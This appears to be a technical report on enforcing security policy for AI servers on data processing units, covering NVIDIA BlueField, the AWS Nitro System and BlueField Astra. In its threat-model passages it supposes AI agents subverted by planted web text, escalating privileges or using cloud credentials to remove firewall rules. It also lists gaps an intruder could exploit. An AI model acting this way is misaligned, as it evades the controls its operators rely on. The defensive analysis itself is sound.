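# Enforcing security for AI workloads on data processing units: independence from the host, cost and dependence on one vendor

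## What a data processing unit is and what it means to enforce policy outside the host

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It handles a server's network traffic, storage connections and security functions in place of the server's main processors. The host consists of those main processors, their memory and operating system, and the customer's programs. Part of the DPU's appeal is commercial, since a cloud operator can rent out processor cores that no longer handle virtual switching and encryption, as Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs*. The rest is security. A firewall on the host shares a machine with the programs it should contain. Moving the firewall to the card puts it on a second computer, which an intruder who takes over the host still has to get past.

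NVIDIA now markets this property to companies that run AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and takes actions on its own. Its June 2026 datasheet for the BlueField-4 card lists "isolated trust domains" and real-time threat detection for AI workloads. A trust domain is a set of hardware and software under common control that outside code cannot alter. Whether a card is a trust domain depends on who can administer it and what else connects the server to the outside world.

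### The parts of the card

*A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) sorts network cards into three generations. A traditional card uses fixed circuits to send and receive data. An offload card also handles set tasks such as checksums, but its owner cannot load new programs onto it. A SmartNIC runs programs that its owner writes, though the survey acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition of "SmartNIC". *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) reserves "DPU" for a card that also has general-purpose processors running their own Linux system. This distinction is useful for security because a card with its own operating system can have its own administrator.

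NVIDIA's BlueField-3 is a good example of a data processing unit because researchers have benchmarked it extensively. Its central component is an embedded switch, which compares packet headers with a table of rules and forwards, drops or counts packets at 400 gigabits per second. It also has a data-path accelerator with 16 small cores and 256 threads, which is programmable but weak. Sixteen Arm cores, similar to those in a phone, have 32 gigabytes of their own memory. *SkimROOT* (2025), a project that filters particle-physics data on a BlueField-3, describes these cores running Ubuntu Linux, with 128 gigabytes of storage and support for Docker containers. Other fixed circuits encrypt and compress data. The unit connects to the host through PCIe, the internal link that graphics cards also use.

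The Arm cores are off the main path. They process a packet only if the switching hardware forwards it to them, according to *XenoFlow* (2025), a paper on a load balancer built on the same card.

The card also has access paths that carry no customer traffic. *A Comprehensive Study on Optimizing Systems with Data Processing Units* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes two on the older BlueField-2. Through a separate 1-gigabit management port, an operator can reach the Arm cores without going through the host. The other path, called RShim, uses a driver on the host to expose the card's management interfaces to the host's operating system for installation and debugging.

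BlueField-4 has the same design on a larger scale, with 64 Arm cores, up to 128 gigabytes of memory and an 800-gigabit network connection. It has its own management controller and, again, a 1-gigabit management port. Intel's IPU E2200 and AMD's Pensando Salina 400 also combine Arm cores with a programmable packet pipeline.

### One packet's way out

Suppose a program on the host sends a customer record to a database on another server. The host's operating system wraps the record in a packet, writes the destination address and port number into the header, and hands the packet to what looks like an ordinary network interface. The packet crosses the PCIe link to the embedded switch, which searches its table for a matching rule. A new connection has no matching rule, so the switch passes the packet to the Arm cores, where it arrives at a representor, a stand-in for the host's interface on the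 card's Linux system. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* calls this route the slow path.

A virtual switch, which is ordinary software running on the Arm cores, compares the packet with the operator's policy. If the policy forbids the connection, the software drops the packet before it reaches the database. If the policy allows it, the software forwards the packet and writes a rule into the embedded switch, so that every later packet of that connection takes the fast path through the hardware.

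The policy software may therefore handle one packet out of millions, which lets the card keep up with the network. It also means that when someone changes a policy, a connection that already has a rule in the hardware continues until something deletes the rule.

Headers are also nearly all that the fast path can use. In the description by Chang and colleagues, the embedded switch can match, meter and count, and it cannot do work that updates a data structure for each packet. Moving such work to the data-path accelerator helps up to a point. For a detector of denial-of-service attacks, their model predicts that the accelerator could take a quarter of the packets at full line rate while its working data fit in a 1.5-megabyte cache, and about 1 percent once they do not. (These are calculations from benchmarks, and nobody has yet confirmed them on a finished system.)

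Encryption further reduces what a card in the network path can inspect. *TurboRetry* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that QUIC, the protocol beneath the newest version of HTTP, hides its own control information from devices along the way. The card can control where data go much more easily than it can judge what the data contain.

### Why the check leaves the host

The older arrangement runs a security agent on the host. This is a program, unrelated to AI agents, that filters traffic or watches for suspicious behaviour. It can withstand an intruder with an ordinary user's rights, but an intruder with administrator rights can stop it, rewrite its rules, or alter the operating system so that it keeps running on false information. None of this requires a flaw in the agent, because the agent depends on the operating system for all its information and actions, and the intruder controls that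 system.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, examined this difficulty for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine. Operating systems of the time mostly ran with memory protection suspended, because they needed access to all of memory. They also contained 100,000 instructions or more. A user who found one exploitable flaw in that code could gain the operating system's unrestricted access and use it to suspend the controls.

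Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, make the corresponding argument for AI agents. Many current safeguards are instructions in the agent's prompt or training that shapes its judgement, so the agent has to enforce the rules on itself. Text planted in a web page can therefore subvert the agent and its safeguards together. They propose to put the check in a "sidecar", a separate component that intercepts each agent's requests and takes its rules from a control plane outside the agent's reach. This moves the check out of the agent but not necessarily off the host, and if the sidecar runs as a process on the same machine, an attacker who compromised the machine would compromise the sidecar too.

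A DPU keeps the rules in memory separate from the host's, under a different operating system. An intruder with full control of the host can submit any packet to the card, with any contents and a forged header, but the rules on the card determine whether it goes through. The intruder can still read and alter everything on the host and reach every destination the policy allows. If the customer database is an allowed destination, the card will pass a command that deletes the customer records.

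### Anderson's reference monitor, applied to a card

Security engineers still judge such arrangements by a standard from the main volume of the Air Force study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). It describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to be invoked every time, and to be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

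Anderson's example of failure was the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would not solve the problem, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since test teams had already broken in several times.

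The modern name for "always invoked" is complete mediation, which means that every relevant access passes through the control. Rasifard, Farahani Khojasteh and colleagues (2026) argue in *SADRA* that a SmartNIC can provide both complete mediation and resistance to tampering when the host is untrusted. Their system places a controller on the only route between each computer and a shared pool of memory, and the host cannot modify the controller's state. Both properties depend on how the system is set up, so plugging in a card does not by itself provide them.

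Complete mediation requires all traffic to pass through the DPU. *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's account of an August 2026 talk, gives the bandwidth of one tray of servers in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform. Four links of 1.6 terabits per second connect the graphics processors to those in other servers, and one link of 0.8 terabits per second goes through the DPU. If the DPU controls only its own link, about 89 percent of the tray's bandwidth bypasses it. NVIDIA itself made this point to argue for a product that extends the DPU's control to the other links. Any server with a second, ordinary network card has the same gap on a smaller scale.

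How well a DPU resists tampering from the host depends on how it is administered. BlueField DPUs leave the factory in a mode that NVIDIA labels "host-trusted". In that mode, an administrator on the host can issue one command that, after a reset, turns a BlueField-3 into a plain network adapter with its Arm cores inactive, so the policy software no longer runs. An operator can lock the host out with restricted settings, but these are not the default. Even with them, security depends on the hardware and software that separate the host from the card, and researchers have found flaws in both.

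Moving enforcement to a separate card does not help meet the requirement that the enforcement mechanism be small enough to check. That requirement applies to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Rasifard and colleagues count the controller's logic, keys and stored state as part of theirs, along with any firmware or management component that could change that state. By the same rule, a BlueField's trusted computing base includes a general-purpose Linux system, the container software, NVIDIA's drivers, the firmware and the management controller. Together these contain far more code than the operating system Anderson rejected as too big to check.

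Enforcement hardware can be small. Rasifard and colleagues built their check as a fixed circuit on a reprogrammable chip. Throughput was 89.5 gigabits per second with the check and 90 to 91 without it. They also proved the check's security properties, but only for a formal model of the design. Anderson wanted both such a proof and a demonstration that the finished machine corresponds to the model.

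### Independent of whom

Enforcing policy outside the host helps against some attackers and is irrelevant to others. The least powerful is a compromised AI agent, which somebody has misled with planted text but which still has only the rights of its own account. A compromised host administrator controls everything on the host. It makes little difference whether the attacker is a dishonest employee, a thief with a password, or an agent that used a flaw to raise its own privileges.

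A hostile bare-metal tenant starts from the same position without breaking in, because they rent a whole server and have full administrative rights on it from the first day. They have weeks to experiment and may target other customers. A person with physical access can replace the card with an ordinary one. Anderson left physical security outside his concept, and Rasifard and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their claims.

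The vendor may also be compromised. Anderson warned that when the manufacturer maintains the software, the customer cannot certify that nobody has inserted a "trap door", a hidden way to suspend the controls. He was writing about operating systems, but an operator who installs a card maker's firmware updates is in much the same position.

We can judge how well a control works against these people by asking five questions. For example, the control might be a rule that a server may contact only the company's database.

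1. Is the control independent of the workload? An AI agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and tries to upload a file to a stranger's server. Its account has no right to edit the rule, so the upload fails. A well-configured firewall on the host would pass this test too.
2. Is it independent of the host's administrator? An intruder steals the administrator's password and deletes the host's firewall. A copy of the rule on the card stays in force, provided that the password opens nothing on the card.
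3. Is it independent of the operator? An employee of the cloud company logs in to the card through the management port and adds an exception. The card accepts the change as ordinary administration.
4. Is it independent of the hardware vendor? The vendor signs a firmware update that ignores the rule for one address. The card verifies the signature, finds it genuine and starts the new firmware.
5. Can an outsider check it? An auditor asks the card for attestation, a signed statement by the hardware of which firmware and software it is running. The auditor learns the version. Whether that version applies the rule correctly is another matter, and outsiders have little to go on: the *XenoFlow* researchers had to infer the abilities of BlueField-3's packet-processing cores from benchmarks, because NVIDIA's documentation gives their number (64 to 128) and no further detail.

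A yes to one question implies nothing about the next. A cloud company that installs the cards itself wants a yes to the first two questions but has little reason to want a yes to the third, because the card is there to keep the company in control of a machine while a stranger uses it. Physical access also belongs mostly under the third question, because the operator decides who enters the building.

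### Refusing a request and reacting to it

An inline control sits in the path and can refuse a request before it takes effect. An out-of-band control observes from outside the path and reacts afterwards. (The management port on a DPU also carries the name "out-of-band", but only because it is separate from the data network.)

Wu and colleagues used a BlueField-3 to build an inline control against floods of fake QUIC connection requests. The card sends each new client a token and waits for the client to return it, which proves that the client's address is real. The data-path accelerator then forwards verified connections to the host and discards the rest. In their tests, a server that ran the same check on its own processors could withstand at most 209,000 attack packets per second. When the card ran the check, the server withstood 3 million without losing any.

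The denial-of-service detector that Chang and colleagues modelled responds only after an attack has begun. The embedded switch detects that a destination is receiving too much traffic, and the accelerator counts how many different sources are sending it. Past a threshold, the card alerts the host, which in production would install a rule to drop or slow the attack. Packets that arrive before the rule exists get through. This hardly matters for a flood that lasts an hour if the rule takes effect after the first second. But a data thief could send up to 50 gigabytes in that second on a 400-gigabit link, and a later rule can't recover the data. The design also relies on the host to install the rule, which is sensible when the attack comes from outside but gives no protection if the host is the attacker.

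Operators of inline controls have to decide what happens when the controls break. Wu and colleagues wanted theirs to fail open, so that if the card's check stops working, the host takes over and customers still get served. A rule against sending data to unknown recipients would normally need to fail closed, so that a broken check stops the traffic, even though service is lost. According to NVIDIA, a host with a BlueField card has no network access at startup until the virtual switch on the card's Arm cores has loaded its rules. These are the card's default rules, and traffic starts automatically once they load, so an operator who wants the server cut off until the company's own policy has loaded has to arrange that separately.

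## The AWS Nitro System: enforcement on cards built by the cloud operator

A company that buys BlueField cards has to lock the host out of them itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designs its own cards and installs them in its own servers, so it can lock the host out before customers use the machines. Its Nitro System underlies all modern machines in EC2, AWS's server rental service. The blog Perspectives, written from inside AWS, says the company uses millions of Nitro chips a year and that nobody else uses them.

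A hypervisor divides a conventional cloud server into virtual machines for different customers. It also runs their virtual networks and disks on the same processors that run the customers' programs. AWS spent years moving this work off those processors and finished in 2017 with the C5 family of machines, according to AWSInsider (2024).

### What moved off the host

*The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024) describes a server whose main board holds the processors and memory that customers use. Everything that communicates with anything outside that board runs on one or more Nitro cards, according to the paper's chapter *The components of the Nitro System*. One card handles the customer's private network, another handles disks that the customer reaches over the network, and a third handles disks inside the server. The main card, the Nitro Controller, manages the other cards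 and receives commands from the EC2 control plane, the services that create, change and delete customers' machines.

Annapurna Labs, a chip company that Amazon bought in 2015, designs the hardware, and AWS engineers write the firmware. The cards communicate over a private network that the main board cannot use, but they share a case, a power supply and PCIe links with the host.

A separate security chip on the main board intercepts every attempt to write to the board's permanent storage, including the memory that holds firmware. Without it, a tenant with full control of the processors could leave altered firmware for the next customer.

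The hypervisor now has only a few jobs, which are to receive start and stop commands from the Controller, divide up memory and processor cores, and assign devices to virtual machines. It has no network software, general-purpose file system or command line, so an intruder who broke into it would have no direct route to Amazon's internal network.

### How a server starts

A Nitro server starts its Controller before its main processors, whereas on an ordinary server the main processors start first and then set up the network card. The security chip controls the main processors' reset pins and holds the processors in reset while the Controller starts.

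The Controller starts with code built permanently into its chip. This code computes a fingerprint of the next piece of firmware and checks it before running that firmware. A trusted platform module, a chip that protects encryption keys, releases the keys for the next stage only if the fingerprints match. If anything has changed, the remaining data stay encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service. AWS has also checked the startup code using formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof, because a flaw in the permanent part would be in every chip.

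Once running, the Controller verifies the startup firmware of the main board and the management controller, a small processor that can switch the server on and off. It then signals the security chip to release both. If the customer wants virtual machines, the Controller gives the main board a read-only disk containing a signed copy of the hypervisor, and the board starts from that disk.

### A packet and a disk request

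According to *Nitro* (martoc, 2019), an attendee's notes on an AWS talk, when a program on a rented machine sends a packet, the network card applies traffic limits, routing and the customer's firewall rules, called "security groups". The card also wraps the packet in an outer header so that many customers' private networks can share Amazon's cables. Recent versions also encrypt the traffic if the destination server has a compatible card, using keys that exist in readable form only in the cards' memory.

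Disks involve more parties, as AWS's *Putting the pieces together* shows for a customer who attaches an encrypted network disk to a running machine:

1. The customer sends a command to attach the disk. AWS checks who the customer is and whether they may do this.
2. The disk's encryption key is itself encrypted, under a master key that never leaves Amazon's key management service. The storage control plane sends the encrypted key to that service together with a public key belonging to one particular server.
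3. The key service checks that the same customer may use the master key. It decrypts the disk's key and encrypts it again so that only a Nitro card in that server can read it.
4. The card decrypts the key and keeps it in temporary memory for as long as the disk is attached. The disk then appears to the customer's operating system as an ordinary solid-state drive.
5. The card encrypts every block of data before sending it to the storage servers.

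The permission checks happen when the customer attaches the disk. After that, the card serves reads and writes from the customer's operating system, so an intruder who controls that system can read the whole disk unless the customer has added their own encryption.

A bare-metal tenant uses the same cards, and they matter most in this case because AWS has no software of its own on the main processors. With no hypervisor to assign the disk, the storage card signals the disk's arrival directly to the main processor. The Controller can still stop or reset the machine through its private connection to the management controller and through the security chip.

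AWS also restricts which components may initiate communication. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller, the Controller waits for commands from the control plane, and neither initiates contact in normal operation. Logs leave the server only when the control plane collects them. AWS can therefore treat any outgoing request from the hypervisor or the Controller as a sign of a fault or a break-in. This would not catch an attacker who sent no outgoing requests, or one who hid information in replies to legitimate commands.

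### What AWS claims about its own staff

The cards protect AWS from its tenants, and AWS claims that the design also protects tenants from AWS. AWS says there is no mechanism for any person or system to log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's machine, or read customer data on encrypted disks. Staff maintaining a server can use only a fixed set of administrative commands. AWS authenticates and logs these commands, and none of them returns customer data.

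Several parts of the design support this. The hypervisor has no login to abuse, the cards hold the keys, and the server accepts only signed software. The policy also means that engineers sometimes cannot investigate a rare fault on the production server where it appears, and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on special debugging hardware. One would expect this inconvenience if the claim were true, though it is hardly proof.

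The claim is about customers' data. It does not rule out AWS changing a card's network rules, which have to reach the card through Amazon's own systems.

### What NCC Group examined

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the resulting report, assesses seven claims. Four are that AWS employees cannot log in to a host, reach customer content through administrative commands, read encrypted disks or read encrypted network traffic. Two more are that these commands always require authorisation and always leave a log entry. The last is that hosts run only tested, signed software, which no employee can install directly.

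Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supports all seven. They also thought that the damage from a malicious insider would resemble that from a small hardware failure, partly because quotas limit how many systems one employee's permissions can affect.

Redford and Kuan based these conclusions on interviews with Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and on documents, some of which AWS let them read only on its own system. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine in detail how AWS had implemented any component. The cards, their firmware and software, the hypervisor and physical security were out of scope. They could not attest that the information AWS gave them was accurate, or that the finished system matched the design. If a developer had accidentally left a debugging login in a card's firmware, this review could easily have missed it.

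AWS describes the result more broadly. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Amazon engineer Saidi writes that third parties such as NCC Group have "independently validated our approach". That is fair if "approach" means the design, but the review is weak evidence about the servers in Amazon's data centres.

### What AWS has proved

Formal verification can address part of this gap, because it applies to code as well as to designs. AWS has used it on two very different parts of Nitro.

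AWS reports a proof that the code on the card that reads the Controller's incoming control messages is free of memory errors, whatever the network sends. If the proof's assumptions hold, an attacker cannot take over the Controller with a malformed message that corrupts its memory. The proof does not show that the Controller would reject a well-formed message carrying a harmful order.

The other, much larger proof concerns the Nitro Isolation Engine, which AWS announced in December 2025 and released in 2026. The engine runs on the host's main processors, beneath the hypervisor. It exists because the cards cannot isolate virtual machines that share one server's memory. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and where they run, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting on it.

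Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains why AWS separated the two. The older hypervisor also handled business logic, device drivers and features specific to AWS, and its developers had not written it with proof in mind. (The design paper lists support for peripheral drivers among the things the hypervisor lacks. Perhaps the two documents mean different kinds of driver.)

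To verify the engine, researchers wrote a contract for each operation, stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For example, a virtual processor that asks to switch itself on must already be on, so the contract requires the engine to return an error code and leave everything else unchanged. The researchers then used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the code always finishes and satisfies the contracts. The proof also rules out memory errors and crashes.

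Confidentiality needs a different argument, because a program can follow its instructions exactly and still leak a secret. The proof compares two machines that look the same to an observer but hold different secrets. If an operation made them look different, the observer would learn something about the secrets. The proof shows that the engine's operations never make them look different, except by revealing information that a virtual machine is allowed to release. A companion proof of integrity shows that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of another unchanged.

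The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines, as reported in Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025), to about 330,000 by 2026, as reported by Chong, Dockins and colleagues. By their account, the proofs covered the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility functions, and part of the handling of memory faults and other interruptions. The proofs did not yet cover the management of devices attached through PCI, the family of standards that includes PCIe, or the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to virtual machines.

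The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and that the Rust compiler correctly translates the engine's source code into processor instructions. It would not cover a processor flaw that leaked data between virtual machines, or a mistake in the researchers' model of the system.

AWS calls the result the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. The word "commercial" is needed because university researchers had already built SeKVM, a hypervisor with a mathematical proof of security, which Columbia Engineering announced in 2021. Still, Amazon's proof is more useful to customers who rent servers with Graviton5, the company's newest general-purpose processor, because it covers an engine that is on by default on those servers, while SeKVM is a prototype.

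The engine does not protect bare-metal tenants, whose servers have no hypervisor. Its proof also does not show that the network card applies firewall rules correctly, and applying such rules is the kind of enforcement that DPU makers sell.

### Servers with AI accelerators

AWS promotes Nitro for AI work as a way to keep prompts, outputs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) away from Amazon's staff. In the presentation *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Amazon engineer Wilson (2026) states that confidentiality extends across AI accelerators "by design".

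Less evidence has been published for AI servers than for ordinary servers. On a shared server, the hypervisor assigns each graphics processor or other accelerator to a virtual machine. Accelerators normally attach through PCI, and the functions that Chong and colleagues had not yet verified include the management of PCI devices. Many AI servers also link their accelerators directly to one another. AWS's description of the Nitro components does not explain how AWS controls those links, so a customer cannot tell from it whether the cards mediate all traffic between accelerators.

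### The five questions for an AWS customer

Nitro is ordinarily independent of the workload, because an AI agent's account on the rented machine cannot control the card. But customers change their firewall rules by sending commands to AWS, which checks the identity and permissions behind each command. An agent that holds cloud credentials with the right permission can remove a firewall rule without attacking anything.

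With the same reservation, enforcement on the cards is also independent of the host's administrator. The design covers even a hostile bare-metal tenant, who cannot rewrite the firmware and can reach the network only through the cards. The public evidence for this is mostly Amazon's own account, because NCC Group did not examine the cards.

Enforcement on Nitro cards is largely independent of any single AWS employee, but not of AWS as a company. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes review by several people and gradual release for every change to Nitro code, and Redford and Kuan judged that neither an operator nor a Nitro developer could slip in unauthorised functions. But the company itself can approve any change. It writes and signs the firmware, and can update the cards while customers' machines are running.

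AWS is both the cloud operator and the hardware vendor, so the answer to the fourth question is no. However, customers have to trust one fewer company than they would with a cloud that buys its cards from NVIDIA.

Outsiders can check some parts of the Nitro System. AWS offers attestation through NitroTPM, a virtual security chip, and through Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments inside a rented machine. Customers can use these to confirm which software started there before releasing a secret to it, and AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests they can even shut out their own administrators. But Amazon's hardware and software produce the signed statement, so relying on it requires trusting Nitro. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by outside researchers at Trail of Bits, reports potential bugs that could compromise enclaves and advises developers on avoiding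 them, but it covers how customers use enclaves rather than the security of the Nitro cards.

### One company in every role

When one company designs, operates and verifies a control, it can make the same mistaken assumption at all three stages. Researchers can buy a BlueField card and test NVIDIA's claims about it, but nobody outside AWS can buy a Nitro card. An independent laboratory has to rent a server and test the card from the tenant's side, or wait for an invitation from AWS.

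AWS could also depart from its policy in future, by choice or because someone else, such as a government, forced it to. Redford and Kuan expressly gave no assurance about either case. A new signed update that made such a change would pass every check in the startup sequence.

Amazon's reply is partly legal. Wilson points out that AWS has written its restrictions on operator access into its service terms, so a breach would have legal consequences as well as damage its reputation. He also cites the NCC Group review and a technical paper on the isolation engine, and dismisses claims without assurance as "veneer security". AWS's *Nitro System security in context* adds that auditors examine its environments continuously. Redford and Kuan argue that AWS employees have no reason to want customers' data and that accessing it would be against the company's business interests.

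These are decent reasons to doubt that a curious employee is reading customers' files. They help less against a court order, which the company may have an incentive to comply with, and a contract helps only a customer who finds out it was breached. Saidi says that AWS will let third parties inspect the isolation engine's source code and proofs. This is the most promising part of the reply, but it is still a plan. It would let outsiders check the argument for the engine, but he makes no such promise for the firmware on the cards.

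Microsoft and Google have taken similar approaches. Microsoft's Azure Boost moves networking, storage and management work from the host to separate hardware. In 2024 Microsoft announced a DPU of its own design for Azure Boost, the year after it bought the DPU start-up Fungible. Google's Titanium also moves such work to special-purpose chips and cards. Google developed the card for its C3 machines jointly with Intel, whereas Amazon and now Microsoft design their own hardware. In all three clouds the operator chooses the card and controls the policy software on it, and a customer who distrusts that arrangement can't substitute another card.

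## BlueField Astra: keeping a bare-metal tenant from configuring its own network

A cloud company that does not design its own cards has to build this separation from parts it can buy, which is difficult on bare-metal AI servers. Lambda, which rents out graphics processors, offers bare-metal servers from NVIDIA's Vera Rubin line with no hypervisor between the tenant's programs and the hardware. The tenant gets the machine's full speed but can also send commands to any device that accepts them from the host.

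Some of those devices are network adapters. An AI server usually connects to two networks. The front-end network, which NVIDIA calls "north-south", links the server to users, storage and the internet. The back-end network, or "east-west", links graphics processors in different servers so that they can work on one model together, and it has its own fast adapters, called SuperNICs. In a January 2026 post, NVIDIA says that cloud companies already ran their policy software on BlueField cards for the front-end network, but that host software traditionally configured the SuperNICs.

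According to Armada's *DOCA Catalog*, when a BlueField-3 works as a SuperNIC, the program that sets its routing and congestion control runs on the host. (DOCA is NVIDIA's software kit and set of services for its BlueField cards.) A bare-metal tenant can stop the host program or change the settings directly. If the separation between tenants depends on those settings, the tenant can remove it.

### Locking the host out of one card

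BlueField cards have three operating modes. In DPU mode, the factory setting for DPUs, the Arm cores are active but the host's administrator can switch the card to NIC mode, which makes it a plain network adapter. Zero-trust mode keeps the Arm cores running and takes management functions away from the host. NVIDIA lists five restrictions:

- **Port ownership:** the host cannot make itself the owner of the physical network port, a role that carries control over the port's settings.
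- **Hardware counters:** the host cannot read the card's counts of traffic through the port.
- **Tracer:** the host cannot use this firmware debugging tool.
- **RShim:** the host loses this installation and debugging path to the card.
- **Firmware:** the card restricts the host's ability to write new firmware to it.

The host's administrator cannot switch off zero-trust mode either. The data centre's administrator now holds all these powers and uses them from the card's Linux system or through its management controller.

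Operators can apply the restrictions one at a time, so a server described as "zero-trust" may not have all five. According to NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the manual for the command that sets the restrictions, removing RShim requires a power cycle, and blocking the tracer, the counters and port ownership requires a firmware reset. If an operator runs the command but hands over the server without power-cycling it, RShim remains open to the tenant.

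One command on the card's Linux system also lifts the restrictions and restores the host's privileges, and NVIDIA provides no way to disable that command. Zero-trust mode therefore protects the card from the host only while the tenant cannot access the Arm cores.

### Setting up a card without the host

An operator who distrusts the host cannot use it to install the card's software. NVIDIA's answer is the DOCA Platform Framework (DPF), which sets up and updates large numbers of cards. It is built on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. In a zero-trust deployment, DPF reaches each card through its separate management port and sends instructions to its management controller using Redfish, a standard protocol for administering hardware. Setup works roughly like this:

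1. The operator connects the card's management port to the management network. NVIDIA's *DPU Provisioning via Redfish API* also requires the operator to reset the management controller to factory settings first.
2. DPF scans a range of network addresses and creates a record for each card it finds.
3. DPF installs the card's software through the management controller. If the operator has asked for Secure Boot, which makes the card start only signed software, DPF configures that too and restarts the Arm cores.
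4. Someone switches the whole server off and on. DPF cannot do this itself because it has no control over the host. NVIDIA's *Zero Trust Advanced Configuration* allows two hours, after which the credential that the card needs to join the management cluster expires and setup stalls. An operator can automate the restart with a script.
5. The card joins the cluster and receives its services, such as routing software. The host stays outside the cluster.

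This procedure keeps the tenant away from the card's setup, but it makes the management network a more valuable target, because an intruder there could change the policy on many servers at once. That network is also not isolated from the internet, because NVIDIA's *DPF System Prerequisites for Zero Trust* requires every machine, including the cards, to have internet access to download software. Any BlueField cards in the machines that run DPF must be in NIC mode, so they cannot enforce policy in the same way, and the operator has to protect those machines by other means.

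### Extending control to the back-end adapters

Zero-trust mode protects a single BlueField card. The command that sets it does not work on ordinary ConnectX adapters, and NVIDIA does not support it on a BlueField in NIC mode, the factory default for BlueField-3 SuperNICs. An operator could switch those SuperNICs to DPU mode, but would lose the lower power consumption and better network performance that NVIDIA claims for NIC mode. A tenant locked out of the front-end card might therefore still be able to configure the back-end adapters.

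NVIDIA designed BlueField Astra (Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture) to close this gap and announced it in January 2026 for the Vera Rubin NVL72. CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI servers, describes the NVL72 as a rack with 72 graphics processors and 36 main processors. Each server in the rack is a compute tray with a BlueField-4 for the front-end network and ConnectX-9 SuperNICs for the back-end network.

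Each ConnectX-9 adapter has a dedicated connection to the BlueField-4. The operator sends policy to the BlueField-4 through its management port, and software on its Arm cores installs the resulting rules in the adapters, which apply them to the tenant's packets. The tenant can still send and receive data through the adapters but, according to NVIDIA, cannot access their management functions.

The packets themselves do not go through the BlueField-4, which would be far too slow. In an August 2026 post, NVIDIA gives these figures for one compute tray:

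| Path | Bandwidth | Where the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end network | 0.8 terabits per second | BlueField-4 |
| Back-end network | 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 terabits per second | ConnectX-9 |
| Total | 7.2 terabits per second | |

The back-end paths together have eight times the capacity of the BlueField-4's network connection. Suppose each of the tray's four graphics processors has to send 100 gigabytes to other servers. This would take half a second over all four back-end paths at full speed, but four seconds through the BlueField-4, even if no user or storage traffic needed the connection at the same time. Graphics processors often have to wait for one another's results, so this delay would leave expensive hardware idle.

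Astra limits what the operator can enforce on the back-end network, because the rules there have to be simple enough for the adapter to apply at full speed. On the front-end network, a program on the BlueField-4 can examine traffic in some detail. An operator would also want to know what a ConnectX-9 does if the BlueField-4 crashes, which NVIDIA's posts do not explain. It might keep applying its last rules, which would preserve the separation but prevent the operator from changing it.

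Network switches can also separate tenants. Netris software can assign both physical switch ports and interfaces on BlueField cards to a tenant's private network, according to a company announcement in the trade publication Pipeline. A tenant who rents a whole server cannot reconfigure the switch at the other end of the cable, so switch rules can provide much of the same separation as Astra. Astra also prevents the tenant from changing the adapter's other settings and lets the operator manage both networks with the same tools. These additional benefits are useful, but smaller than Astra's benefit over a cloud with no separation.

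### Tenant A tries to reach tenant B

Suppose tenants A and B each rent a compute tray in different racks of the same cluster. The operator allows each tenant to reach its own servers and a shared storage service. An attacker fully controls A's host and wants the training data on B's server.

The attacker first sends packets to B's server over the back-end network. The operator's management system holds the policy that forbids this connection, and the BlueField-4 in A's tray has already installed the corresponding rule in the ConnectX-9, which drops the packets before they leave the tray. The attacker can forge the sender's address, but software on the host cannot change which adapter receives the host's packets, so a good rule identifies A by that adapter. The operator can install a matching rule in B's tray to reject anything that gets through.

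The attacker then tries the front-end network, where the BlueField-4 both stores the rule and applies it. NVIDIA's routing service for the card can keep a separate routing table for each tenant's network, and A's table has no route to B.

Next, the attacker tries to change the rules by replacing the host's operating system, installing a modified network driver and sending configuration commands to the ConnectX-9. If Astra works as NVIDIA describes, none of this affects the rules, because the host does not hold them and cannot reach the functions that change them. Restarting the server should not help either. NVIDIA says the BlueField-4 sets up policy before the tenant's software starts, and can itself load the host's operating system over the network.

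The attacker can still reach the shared storage service, where a weak password or a software flaw may expose B's data. They can also look for flaws in the firmware of the ConnectX-9 and the BlueField-4, both of which have to accept data from the host. Or they can try to steal the operator's credentials for the management network, which would let them have the BlueField-4 install a new rule allowing the connection.

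A and B would be harder to separate if they had trays in the same rack, because the graphics processors in a Vera Rubin rack also communicate through NVLink, a separate set of links that lets them work as one large accelerator. According to NVIDIA, NVLink provides 14.4 terabytes per second per tray, many times the bandwidth of the tray's network connections. NVIDIA's January post claims that the BlueField-4 controls "all network I/O" to and from a compute node, but that post and the August one describe control only of the ConnectX-9 and BlueField-4 paths, not of NVLink. An operator who puts two tenants in one rack therefore needs another way to separate them on NVLink.
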